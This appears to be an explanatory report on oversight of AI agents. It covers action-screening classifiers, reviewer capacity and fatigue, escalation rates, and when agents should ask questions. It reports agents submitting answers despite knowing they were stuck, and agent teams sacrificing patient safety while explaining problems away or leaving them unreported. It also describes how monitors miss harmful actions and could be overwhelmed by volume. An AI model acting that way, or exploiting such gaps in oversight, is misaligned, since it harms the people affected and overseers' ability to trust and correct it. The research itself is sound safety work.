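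In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant by a request, which gives them an advantage over a model in judging consent. This supports sending them doubtful questions of consent and relying mostly on the screen to recognize dangerous commands.

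When the system blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer way, and the agent continues. The system stops the agent and asks the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it ends the run. Because a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, it is reasonable to block an action on weaker evidence than would justify interrupting a person.

Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This measures convenience, not safety. At Gusto, another company in the article, about 10% of sessions since mid-May contained at least one refusal, which is presented in the article as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. With 40 actions per session and independent false alarms at a rate of 0.4%, about 15% of sessions would contain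 at least one false alarm. To learn whether the refusals were useful, Gusto would have to check how many of the refused actions were harmful.

One of Gusto's cloud engineers turns the automatic mode off when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each action himself, as Anthropic advises.

### The precision of two screens

The imaginary screen in the running case catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 5% of harmless ones. A stricter screen might catch 75% and flag 1%. It would flag 30 of the 40 harmful actions and about 100 of the 9,960 harmless ones, so its precision would be 30 divided by 130, or 23%.

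| | First screen | Stricter screen |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Harmful actions flagged | 36 | 30 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 498 | about 100 |
| Total flagged | 534 | about 130 |
| Precision | 6.7% | 23% |
| Harmful actions passed | 4 | 10 |

The stricter screen catches six fewer harmful actions but raises about 400 fewer false alarms. Roughly one in four cases in its queue would be harmful, compared with one in fifteen for the looser screen. The difference could affect the reviewer's accuracy as well as the time review takes, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

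The two screens distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones almost equally well, with a d′ of 3.0 for the stricter screen and 2.9 for the first. The stricter screen has higher precision mostly because its criterion is 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the first. An organisation could probably turn one screen into the other by moving a threshold, without training a new model. The best setting depends on how many cases the reviewer can examine.

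Precision also changes with the base rate, even if the screen stays the same. If agents improved and only 20 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the stricter screen would flag 15 of them and still flag about 100 harmless ones. Precision would drop from 23% to 13%, and the reviewer might wrongly conclude that the screen had got worse.

### What nobody sees

Each day the stricter screen passes 9,870 actions, ten of which are harmful. No one reviews the passed actions before they take effect, so even a highly skilled reviewer can't stop the harmful ones.

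Tuning tends to make this worse. Analysts in security centres regularly adjust their rules to remove the noise they see in the alerts that reach them. The people who adjust an agent's screen also hear mostly about needless refusals, so they will tend to keep loosening it.

A screen can also become outdated even if its settings stay the same. Ndichu and colleagues note that the mix of alerts shifts over time, and that tests which ignore the order of events overstate how well a model will perform. Agents gain new tools and take on new kinds of work, so an error rate measured in spring may not apply to actions in autumn.

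Checking a few passed actions at random would do little to correct this. Even if the reviewer spent their full daily capacity of 130 actions on ones that the stricter screen passed, they would come across a harmful one only about once every eight days.

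## Choosing how many cases to escalate

The stricter screen in the running case flags about 130 actions a day, which is as many as the reviewer can examine with care. The two figures in this example match by coincidence. A real organisation has to work out how many cases its reviewers can handle and set the screen to flag about that many, because a screen tuned only to catch as much as possible will usually flag far more.

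### Estimating review capacity

Review capacity is the time available for review divided by the average time a careful review takes. An organisation could estimate that average by timing its reviewers on a few dozen typical cases. It should use the mean, not the median, because a few long cases can fill much of a day. If nine cases in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 12, the median is two minutes but the mean is three. A reviewer with six and a half hours a day could review 130 of these cases, but a plan based on the median would assume 195. Timing overloaded reviewers also gives too low an average, since they are probably hurrying.

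Google limits the number of incidents per on-call shift in much the same way, counting all the alerts with one underlying cause as a single incident. Google's *Being On-Call* reports that an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, repairing the damage and writing up what happened, so a 12-hour shift has room for two. A limit of two doesn't suit three-minute cases, but the calculation includes follow-up work, which is easy to leave out when estimating review time. A reviewer who refuses an agent's action may also have to explain why, correct the instructions and check the next attempt.

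Google's *On-Call* describes a hypothetical team with a budget of two incidents per shift. For a year, it regularly received five per shift, which take 30 hours at six hours each. The engineers had time to limit the immediate damage but rarely to fix the causes. An overloaded reviewer could similarly refuse the same bad command every day because nobody has time to change the agent's permissions.

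### Why a full queue causes delay and haste

A reviewer with capacity for 130 cases should not plan to receive 130. Cases arrive unevenly, and a reviewer cannot save the idle minutes of a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. The standard formula for a simple queue, with random arrivals and widely varying case lengths, gives the average wait before a review starts:

average wait = minutes per case × load / (1 − load)

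Load is the share of the reviewer's time that cases take up. With three-minute cases, the wait grows slowly at first as load rises, then very fast.

| Load | Cases per day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 104 | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 117 | 27 minutes |
| 95% | about 124 | 57 minutes |

The formula doesn't work at 100%, because the backlog tends to keep growing. If the stricter screen's daily total varied randomly around 130, it would exceed the reviewer's capacity on about half of days, and by more than half an hour's work on roughly one day in six. An agent waiting for approval sits idle during these delays. If the action has already taken effect, any harm continues until the reviewer gets to the case.

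The screen's own decisions cause part of the delay. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models a system that sends some social media posts to human moderators. The wait depends on how many posts the system sends and the order in which moderators review them, so the algorithm balances the delay from congestion against the harm from posts that nobody reviews.

Reviewers can shorten a queue by hurrying. *Queue & AI* (2026) gives a mathematical model of someone who checks AI drafts while other work waits. As the queue fills, each minute of checking delays more work. A person who weighs this delay against the harm from missed errors will check fewer drafts and spend less time on each. This is a sensible response to congestion, so telling reviewers to be thorough without shortening the queue means accepting ever longer delays. At a software company studied by He and colleagues, approvals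 without comment doubled while engaged review stayed flat, which fits the model but does not prove it.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that organisations running several agents set a maximum load per reviewer. It also recommends tracking how old the queued cases are and how long reviewers spend on each, and slowing or pausing the agents when the load exceeds the limit. Both measures matter because a reviewer who hurries can keep the queue short, and the time spent per case would then be the only sign of a problem.

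### The running case with a reviewer added

Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions they examine for three minutes. An organisation would have to measure this figure for its own reviewers. The stricter screen sends the reviewer 130 cases, including 30 harmful actions, and the reviewer catches 24 of them. Together, the screen and reviewer stop 24 of all 40 harmful actions, an end-to-end catch rate of 60%.

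The looser screen sends the reviewer 534 cases, 36 of which are harmful actions. If the reviewer looks at all of them, each gets 44 seconds. Assuming they recognize 20% of harmful actions at that speed, they catch about seven. If they instead pick 130 cases at random and spend three minutes on each, they see about nine harmful actions and again catch about seven. So the reviewer stops far fewer harmful actions with the looser screen than with the stricter one, even though the looser screen flags more of them.

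| Plan | Harmful actions examined | Hit rate | Caught | End-to-end catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter screen, all 130 with care | 30 | 80% | 24 | 60% |
| Looser screen, all 534 at 44 seconds | 36 | 20% | 7 | 18% |
| Looser screen, random 130 with care | 9 | 80% | 7 | 18% |
| Looser screen, top 130 with care | 29 | 80% | 23 | 58% |

The last row shows that if the looser screen gives each action a score, the reviewer can recover nearly all of the loss by ranking the 534 cases and reading from the top. With bell-shaped scores of equal spread, the top 130 would include about 29 harmful actions, and the reviewer would catch 23. Ranking works this well because the two screens tell harmful actions from harmless ones almost equally well. A yes-or-no result gives the reviewer nothing to rank by, so designers should keep the score even if the screen needs only a threshold.

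Reading from the top also lets the reviewer cover fewer cases on a busy day and more on a quiet one. They can leave slack in their schedule without missing many more harmful actions. A reviewer who planned for 104 cases instead of 130, to keep the load at 80%, would catch about 22 harmful actions instead of 23, because the cases at the bottom of the list are mostly harmless.

The result depends heavily on the reviewer's hit rate after 44 seconds. Skimming would need a hit rate of 67% to match the stricter screen. The assumed rate is 20%, which would be right if every second of a three-minute review were equally useful. Under that assumption, skimming everything gives the same result as reading a random quarter. Skimming is better if the first seconds are the most useful, and worse if a reviewer needs a minute just to understand what the agent was doing.

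### The price of a reviewer's minute

Reading from the top works in the running case because all harmful actions are equally bad and all reviews take equally long. Real cases differ in both respects. A more general rule is to rank them by the harm that a minute of review is expected to avert:

harm averted per minute = (chance the action is wrong × loss if it is wrong × chance the reviewer catches it) / minutes of review

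The reviewer takes cases from the top of this list until the minutes run out. The table applies this rule to the earlier draft edit and customer email, along with two more invented cases. Losses are in minutes of staff time.

| Case | Chance wrong | Loss if wrong | Chance of catching it | Review time | Averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a live database | 10% | 300 | 80% | 6 | 4.0 |
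| Email to 5,000 customers | 1% | 2,000 | 50% | 3 | 3.3 |
| New access role for a service | 5% | 600 | 80% | 12 | 2.0 |
| Edit to a draft | 20% | 2 | 80% | 3 | 0.1 |

The access role and the database change each have an expected loss of 30 minutes, but the access role comes after the email because it takes so long to review. A reviewer with nine minutes should review the database change and the email.

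The last case that fits determines how much a minute of the reviewer's time is worth. With nine minutes available, that value is 3.3 minutes of expected loss, roughly what the organisation gives up if the reviewer spends a minute on something else. With 21 minutes, the access role fits too and the value falls to 2.0. A team that wants its agents' routine edits reviewed can compare the benefit per minute of review with this value. Extra review time saves more staff time than it uses while the value is above one, so the reviewer should stop once it falls below one, even with time left in the day. A fuller calculation would also subtract the losses from needless objections.

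Extra reviewers quickly become less useful. In the running example, when the looser screen's cases are ranked, the reviewer catches one harmful action every 17 minutes on average. But the last case they reach has only about a 5% chance of being harmful, and at that rate they would catch one about every 80 minutes. A second reviewer who took the next 130 cases would raise the daily catch from about 23 to 26. Adding that reviewer is worthwhile if a harmful action sets work back by several days, but not if it sets work back by an hour.

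Escalating a case can also delay other tasks that need the same reviewer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates the extra expected loss when two tasks share one person instead of having one each. In a simple version, the person helps whichever task would lose more by waiting, so the extra loss depends on how much the other task loses. Two agents can therefore share a reviewer with almost no loss if both can wait until the afternoon, but not if both are working on live systems.

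Nobody will know the quantities in the formula precisely, and rough estimates reduce the gain from ranking cases. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) studied a related problem, in which people supply a limited number of labels to correct AI predictions across many tasks. In simulations, a method that learned where human labels helped most needed up to 22.7% fewer labels to match the accuracy of spreading them evenly. In a real survey with 68 tasks, the saving was 4.5%. Targeting probably helps more with catching rare harm than with estimating averages, because the cases differ much more in value, but the smaller saving in the real survey is a reason for caution about any gain predicted by calculation alone.

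Jarmak also argues for targeting a few cases instead of spreading attention across all of them, and treats the size of the review queue as part of a screen's setting. However, Jarmak has not measured review depth or how many defects get through.

### How long to spend on each case

A reviewer also has to decide when to stop reading a case. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute cuts the chance of missing an error by the same proportion. If the reviewer in the running example has an 80% hit rate at three minutes per case, this model predicts 32% at 44 seconds instead of the assumed 20%. Skimming all 534 cases would then catch about 12 harmful actions instead of seven, which is still half as many as the stricter screen catches.

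In Lijo's model, the reviewer should keep checking until the chance that an error remains is too small to justify another minute. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, ten minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes to deal with one that is missed. Checking stops being worthwhile once the chance of a remaining error is below 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%. A draft with a 10% chance of an error should get about 12 minutes of checking, one with a 2% chance about four, and one below 0.85% none. These figures assume the reviewer has nothing else to do. If a minute spent elsewhere in the queue could prevent four minutes of loss, the cut-off would rise to about 3.5%, and the first draft would get about five minutes.

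Underestimating an agent's error rate can lose more time than overestimating it. With the same five-minute search time, Lijo calculates that someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, counting the later damage. Someone who thinks they are ten times more common loses about seven minutes to unnecessary checking. This supports erring towards more checking when an agent is new. Establishing that an agent needs no checking takes many checks. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%, a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error.

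Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer, a Claude model, checked short financial briefs with nine figures each and could look up the true figures one line at a time. When a draft contained one planted error, the reviewer never caught it with no lookups, but caught it 32% of the time with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The first lookup therefore caught much more than a ninth of the errors caught by the full check, which favours some skimming. A reviewer who has to work out the purpose of a long agent run may learn much less in the first few seconds.

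In another test, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the AI reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Based on the time estimates in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of later damage per draft. It corrected every error it looked up, so all the harm came from errors it didn't look up. Adding an instruction to treat the stated error rate as unverified did not clearly help, as 17.5% of the briefs still went out with a wrong figure. An organisation that uses AI reviewers to screen work before human review should be careful what it tells them about an agent's record.

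### When more escalation lets more harm through

The calculations so far assume the reviewer's hit rate stays the same all day. If a reviewer tires with each case, every unnecessary escalation also lowers the chance of catching the next harmful action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this using 125 agent actions, chosen to include many ambiguous or disguised ones. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. An automated guard gave each action a risk score, and every action that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

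This reviewer judges perfectly up to a set number of cases. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per case, to a floor of 20%. Turan varied the threshold to see how many dangerous actions (those labelled for approval or blocking) got through.

| Cases before fatigue begins | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when escalating everything |
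|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Harm was therefore lowest when 64% to 72% of actions were escalated, not 100%. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. An optimum below 100% is plausible wherever reviewers catch a smaller share of problems as they review more cases. The evidence that this happens is mixed, since experts reading breast scans at their own pace mostly improved over a batch. Turan also unrealistically assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes at first.

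The percentages aren't useful as targets. Two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, so a guard that escalated fewer than two thirds was certain to let some dangerous actions through without review. In the running case, where 0.4% of actions are harmful, escalating 64% would send the reviewer 6,400 actions a day.

Turan also asked how far reviewers agree about which actions are risky. Three versions of a language model, instructed to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, labelled all 125 actions. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic version labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so escalating everything else would have produced escalation rates of 30% and 64%. These reviewers were simulated too, and real people might agree more or less, but the gap shows how much an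 escalation rate can depend on who judges the risk.

Turan credits both main ideas to earlier work. The idea of a reviewer who tires comes from FALCON, a method that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) tested on image classification in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. FALCON decides whether an AI model or a person should classify each image, based partly on how many images the person has already handled. Zhang and colleagues simulated the person, whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls. FALCON classified more images correctly than four methods that ignore fatigue, at every division of work between person and AI. The tests measured accuracy, which treats all errors as equally bad, and did not let the simulated person recover during a session.

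The other idea is to assign cases by the cost of errors, within a fixed capacity. It comes from *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), which describes a method called DeCCaF. If one analyst is better than everyone else, a system that ignores capacity will send that analyst every case. DeCCaF estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each case correctly, then finds the best assignment for the whole batch within everyone's limits. In tests on bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts who did not tire, it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

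None of these three studies observed a human reviewer at work. They show that a system could use a fatigue curve or a workload limit if it had one, but an organisation would still have to find out whether its own reviewers get worse as the day goes on. A limit on attention also creates a security risk, since an attacker could wear a reviewer down with volume.

### Whether any escalation rate suits everyone

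Two agents that do the same job equally well can need different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose each system's threshold using half of the cases, then tested on the other half whether the agent and clinician together could reliably get 76% right.

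| System | Correct without review | Share sent for review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review to meet the same target. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better, so more of the cases sent to a clinician needed review. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence levels, which left no usable threshold short of reviewing every case. Coarse scores also distort the comparison because some systems overshoot the target, so Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

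The target matters even more than the choice of system. With a target of 85%, every system needed clinicians to review more than 90% of cases. No clinicians took part in the study, so this result rests on the researchers' assumption that clinicians succeed 90% of the time. If they succeeded only 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still meet the 76% target with the same threshold, but GPT-5.4 would not. The study also keeps the 90% rate fixed however many cases a clinician gets, so it leaves out the effect of workload, which is the subject of Turan's simulation.

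This evidence doesn't support a universal escalation rate. The 1.3% in the running case is just 130 reviews divided by 10,000 actions. It would halve if the agents took twice as many actions, and rise to almost 2% if better evidence let the reviewer finish a careful review in two minutes, but neither change would make the agents safer or more dangerous. A law or company policy that required people to review 10% of all actions would overwhelm this reviewer, and might be far too lax for an agent that only makes payments.

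An organisation can defend an escalation rate based on its reviewers' time, how well its screen ranks cases and the losses it expects. The rate can also be too low to keep reviewers in practice. Google warns that engineers who are rarely on call lose touch with the systems they look after, and has each of them take a shift at least once or twice a quarter. Reviewers who see two cases a month may similarly forget what normal work looks like.

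Even with the stricter screen and a careful reviewer, 16 of the 40 harmful actions get through each day, including 10 that the reviewer never sees. If that is too many, the organisation would have to improve the screen, hire more reviewers, forbid more kinds of action, or give the agents less to do. Raising the escalation rate will not help when the reviewer is already at capacity.

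## When an agent should stop and ask

A screen outside the agent picks cases for the reviewer, and the agent can also stop and ask a question. Answering it takes up the same limited reviewer time, but the question can reveal a problem that a screen would miss, because an agent may be able to tell that it is guessing even when its next action looks ordinary.

### Missing facts and missing permission

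An agent may need to ask because it lacks either a fact that only a person has or the authority to take a step. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives an example of each. In the first, the agent asks which of two files named "final_report.pdf" the user means, and in the second, it knows what it would do but asks whether it may permanently delete a file.

An agent can reasonably use its confidence to decide whether to ask the user for a fact. If it has good grounds for being 99% sure which file the user means, the answer will rarely change what it does. However, being confident that an action is a good idea does not give the agent permission to take it. Nor does that confidence resolve any doubt about what the user has allowed, which is a separate question of fact.

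People disagree about how much permission a request implies. Pochampally wrote 156 short scenarios and had three computer science students label each one. In 12 of them, the user had asked for something narrower than what the agent proposed, such as a calendar review when the agent proposed moving a meeting. In eight of those, a majority of the students would still have let the agent go ahead. The ten AI models in the study were much stricter about such cases.

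An organisation can avoid much of this disagreement by writing its rules down. Pochampally gave three models explicit policies on when to ask, and they scored 97% to 100%. Without explicit rules, models asked less often when doing a task than when judging one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of scenarios when it was shown a proposed action, but stopped to ask in only 4.2% when it carried out the same tasks with tools. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But an agent's account of when it would ask is poor evidence of when it will, so a screen should enforce the permission rules too.

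### Whether a question is worth the interruption

For missing facts, an agent can compare the loss that an answer would prevent with the cost of getting it:

ask when (chance of being wrong) × (loss if wrong) × (chance the answer fixes it) > cost of interrupting

When an agent asks a question, the losses include what the reviewer could have achieved elsewhere in the queue and any harm from keeping the agent waiting. Suppose a question takes the reviewer three minutes, including the time to work out what the agent is doing, and each minute could otherwise avert 3.3 minutes of expected loss. If the wait does no harm, the interruption leaves about 10 minutes of expected loss that the reviewer could have averted elsewhere.

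Suppose an agent is preparing a sales report. The request uses the term "active customers" without defining it and doesn't include a name for the file.

| | Who counts as an active customer? | What should the file be called? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being wrong | 30% | 60% |
| Loss if wrong | 120 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Chance the answer fixes it | 90% | 100% |
| Expected saving | 32 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
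| Cost of interrupting | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Decision | Ask | Go on |

The agent should ask only about the definition of a customer, even though it is twice as likely to be wrong about the file name. Dividing the interruption term by the product of the other two terms gives the chance of error above which the agent should ask. For the definition of a customer, this threshold is 10 / (120 × 0.9), or about 9%. For the file name, it is above 100%, so the agent should not ask even if it is certain to choose badly.

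With the stricter screen in the running example, the reviewer stops 24 harmful actions in 130 reviews, or about 0.18 per review. To be as good a use of the reviewer's time, a three-minute question would need at least an 18% chance of preventing a harmful action that nothing else would have stopped.

The "chance of being wrong" has to mean the chance of doing the wrong thing, which is not the same as being wrong about a fact. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks that make this difference measurable. An agent has to plan something like a delivery route or a staff rota, while a person holds facts that are missing from the agent's records. A solver calculates how much each missing fact matters:

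regret = the smallest, over all plans, of the larger of (loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)

Regret is the worst loss the agent risks if it chooses the safest plan without asking. If the same plan is best whatever the answer, the regret is zero and asking gains nothing. In a task about blending sweets, a changed price for glucose syrup cut the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but left the best recipe the same, while a changed price for maltose altered the recipe. An agent should therefore ask about the price of maltose and not the syrup, even though both affect the profit. Regret measures only the worst case, so an agent that knows how likely each possibility is should also use those probabilities.

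The chance that an answer will fix the problem is easy to overestimate. When the 19 people in Tang and colleagues' study responded to a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. If answers to questions were incomplete that often, the question about active customers would save about 21 minutes instead of 32. It would still be worth asking, but many questions that were barely worth asking before would not be.

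### What an agent can do instead

An agent should look further before asking, because many missing facts are somewhere in its files. If a search through old reports cut the chance of misdefining "active customers" from 30% to 5%, asking would save only about five minutes and would no longer be worthwhile. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents weigh such costs, using 304 tasks with a price for each action. A search of local files cost 18 units, a thorough research tool 260 and paging a person 520.

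Agents handled these prices badly. In 115 tasks, the agent needed the research tool because cheap searches could not find the answer. GPT-5.4 never used it on those tasks and gave up on 45 of them. When Wu and colleagues varied its budget from too small to pay for escalation to more than enough, its escalation rate rose only from 0% to 3%. Two other models overspent on most of the tasks that a cheap search could solve. Escalation here mostly meant using the research tool, not asking a person, and stronger models have since appeared. But an organisation should not assume that telling an agent what a reviewer's time costs will make it ask sensibly. A specific rule, such as "ask before choosing between two customer definitions", is probably safer.

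An agent can often avoid having to ask a question by taking a reversible step. If it is unsure whether the user still needs a file, it can move the file to the trash, where the user can restore it. This reduces the loss if the agent is wrong, but it doesn't give the agent authority it lacks. An agent with no right to change a colleague's access can't change it even for an hour. Preparing an email as a draft solves both problems, because the agent can finish its work and a person still decides whether to send it.

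The agent could **note the assumption and go on**, naming the file itself and mentioning the name in its final report. This suits choices that are easy to change later. It is a bad way to handle a choice that hundreds of later actions depend on, because each action adds to the work of correcting it, and the reviewer may overlook an important assumption in a long list of minor ones.

**Batching questions saves the reviewer time.** If a reviewer spends three minutes on each question, two of them understanding the agent's task, five separate questions take 15 minutes and five asked together take seven. However, an agent often can't tell at the start what it will need to know. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a 25-minute limit on passengers' rides alone didn't change the best plan, but it did once the agent knew the other missing facts. An agent that asked all its questions before starting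 could reasonably have failed to ask about the limit.

### How far to trust an agent's confidence

The asking rule needs an estimate of the agent's chance of being wrong, and the obvious source is the agent itself. Its estimates should be well calibrated, so that it succeeds at, for example, 70% of the tasks on which it reports 70% confidence. They must also discriminate, meaning that the agent reports lower confidence on the tasks it will fail than on those it will complete. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which tasks to ask about.

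Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has not improved on some tests and has worsened on others. The way models were trained may be one reason. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that earlier work trained models to judge whether a single answer was correct, not whether an agent would eventually succeed at a long task.

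Agents are especially overconfident in the middle of long tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through reported an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate. Early confidence was also a weak predictor of which tasks would fail. An organisation could correct for steady overconfidence by checking how often agents that reported 77% in the past succeeded. But if an agent reports much the same confidence on tasks it will complete and tasks it will fail, this correction won't help tell them apart.

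Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out mathematically what an agent should do with such an estimate. The agent in this analysis can hand its task to a stronger model, not to a person. If it hands over, it pays a fixed cost and accepts the risk that the stronger model fails. If it continues, it pays for its remaining steps and accepts its own risk of failure. Comparing the two gives a threshold:

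hand over when the agent's chance of success < q − (cost of handing over / cost of an error) + (cost of remaining steps / cost of an error)

If the stronger model has a 90% chance of success, handing over to it is a tenth as bad as an error, and taking the remaining steps is a twentieth as bad, the agent should hand over when its own chance of success is below 85% (90% − 10% + 5%).

This formula assumes that the agent must decide immediately whether to hand over. An agent can also carry on for a few steps and decide with better evidence, so it should sometimes wait even when the formula favours handing over. Shaikh proves that the best policy is still a threshold, which changes from step to step, if the signs of success or failure at each step are independent given the outcome. This assumption is unrealistic for agent runs, where one mistake often leads to another. Shaikh also shows that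 poor calibration limits how much extra cost the agent can be sure of avoiding, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a more sophisticated rule. In a small test in which a Qwen coding model handed work to a larger one, handing over partway through gave better results than deciding after a complete answer, at the same cost.

When a person replaces the stronger model, both q and the penalty for handing over vary. The person may know the answer to one question and not the next, and each question lengthens the queue for the others. Waiting for better evidence is also riskier when the agent is acting on live systems, because it may take harmful steps in the meantime.

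### Whether agents ask at the right moments

The most direct test of asking is *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026). They took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve and planted 1,131 gaps in them, three to five per task. In 42% of the gaps a necessary detail was missing, in 36% the request was ambiguous, and in 22% the instructions contradicted each other. For example, one database task involves "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person questions, and it had to resolve every gap to pass.

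Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision here is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 penalises agents that ask about everything. An agent that found four of five gaps by asking 50 questions would have 80% recall but only 8% precision, giving it an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

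When the models had all the information from the start, they solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. GPT-5.3 Codex asked only one or two questions per task and rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Most gaps became apparent only as the agent worked. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. This is another reason not to require agents to ask all their questions at the start.

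Training can improve how an agent asks questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps found. On tasks it had not seen, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. Leaving aside the final reward, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap. A larger penalty would raise that threshold, which would suit a team with a busier reviewer.

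Newer models score far higher on *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. On Scale Labs' leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored about 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. These scores appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, since Opus 4.6 now scores 38% instead of 24%. Two thirds of the tasks are also public, so newer models could have trained on them. Even so, the improvement is large enough that the original 4% to 24% no longer describes the best agents.

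The simulated person in HiL-Bench always answers immediately and correctly, and every task has something to ask about. The scores therefore don't show whether an agent can work without asking questions when nothing is missing. Tang and colleagues tested something closer to that by pairing facts that changed the best plan with similar facts that did not. In their example, one vehicle's 10:00 return deadline matters, but another's 10:40 deadline does not. Three of the four recent models they tested asked questions regularly, and these three learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. On the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Across all the tasks, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. Asking more questions would take more of the reviewer's time and might not solve these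 problems.

Instructions to ask can help, but their effect depends on the product. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested several coding agents with detailed guidance and an extra tool for asking. Success rose from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code running Opus 4.7. Telling Codex that it must ask had a strong effect. Claude Code improved more when the instructions stopped it from inferring answers from existing code. An organisation should therefore retest its instructions when it changes agents.

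### Problems that teams of agents leave unreported

When several agents share a job, each may treat a problem as another agent's responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programming agents. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No software could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

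Teams of agents sacrificed patients' safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but five points or less for two older or smaller models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's behavior in one kind of team is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another.

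Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete system and discover that it would miss sick patients. Teams that did discover this were also less likely to try to fix it, and some agents explained the problem away or left it to others. Averaged across models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but much less of it on the news task.

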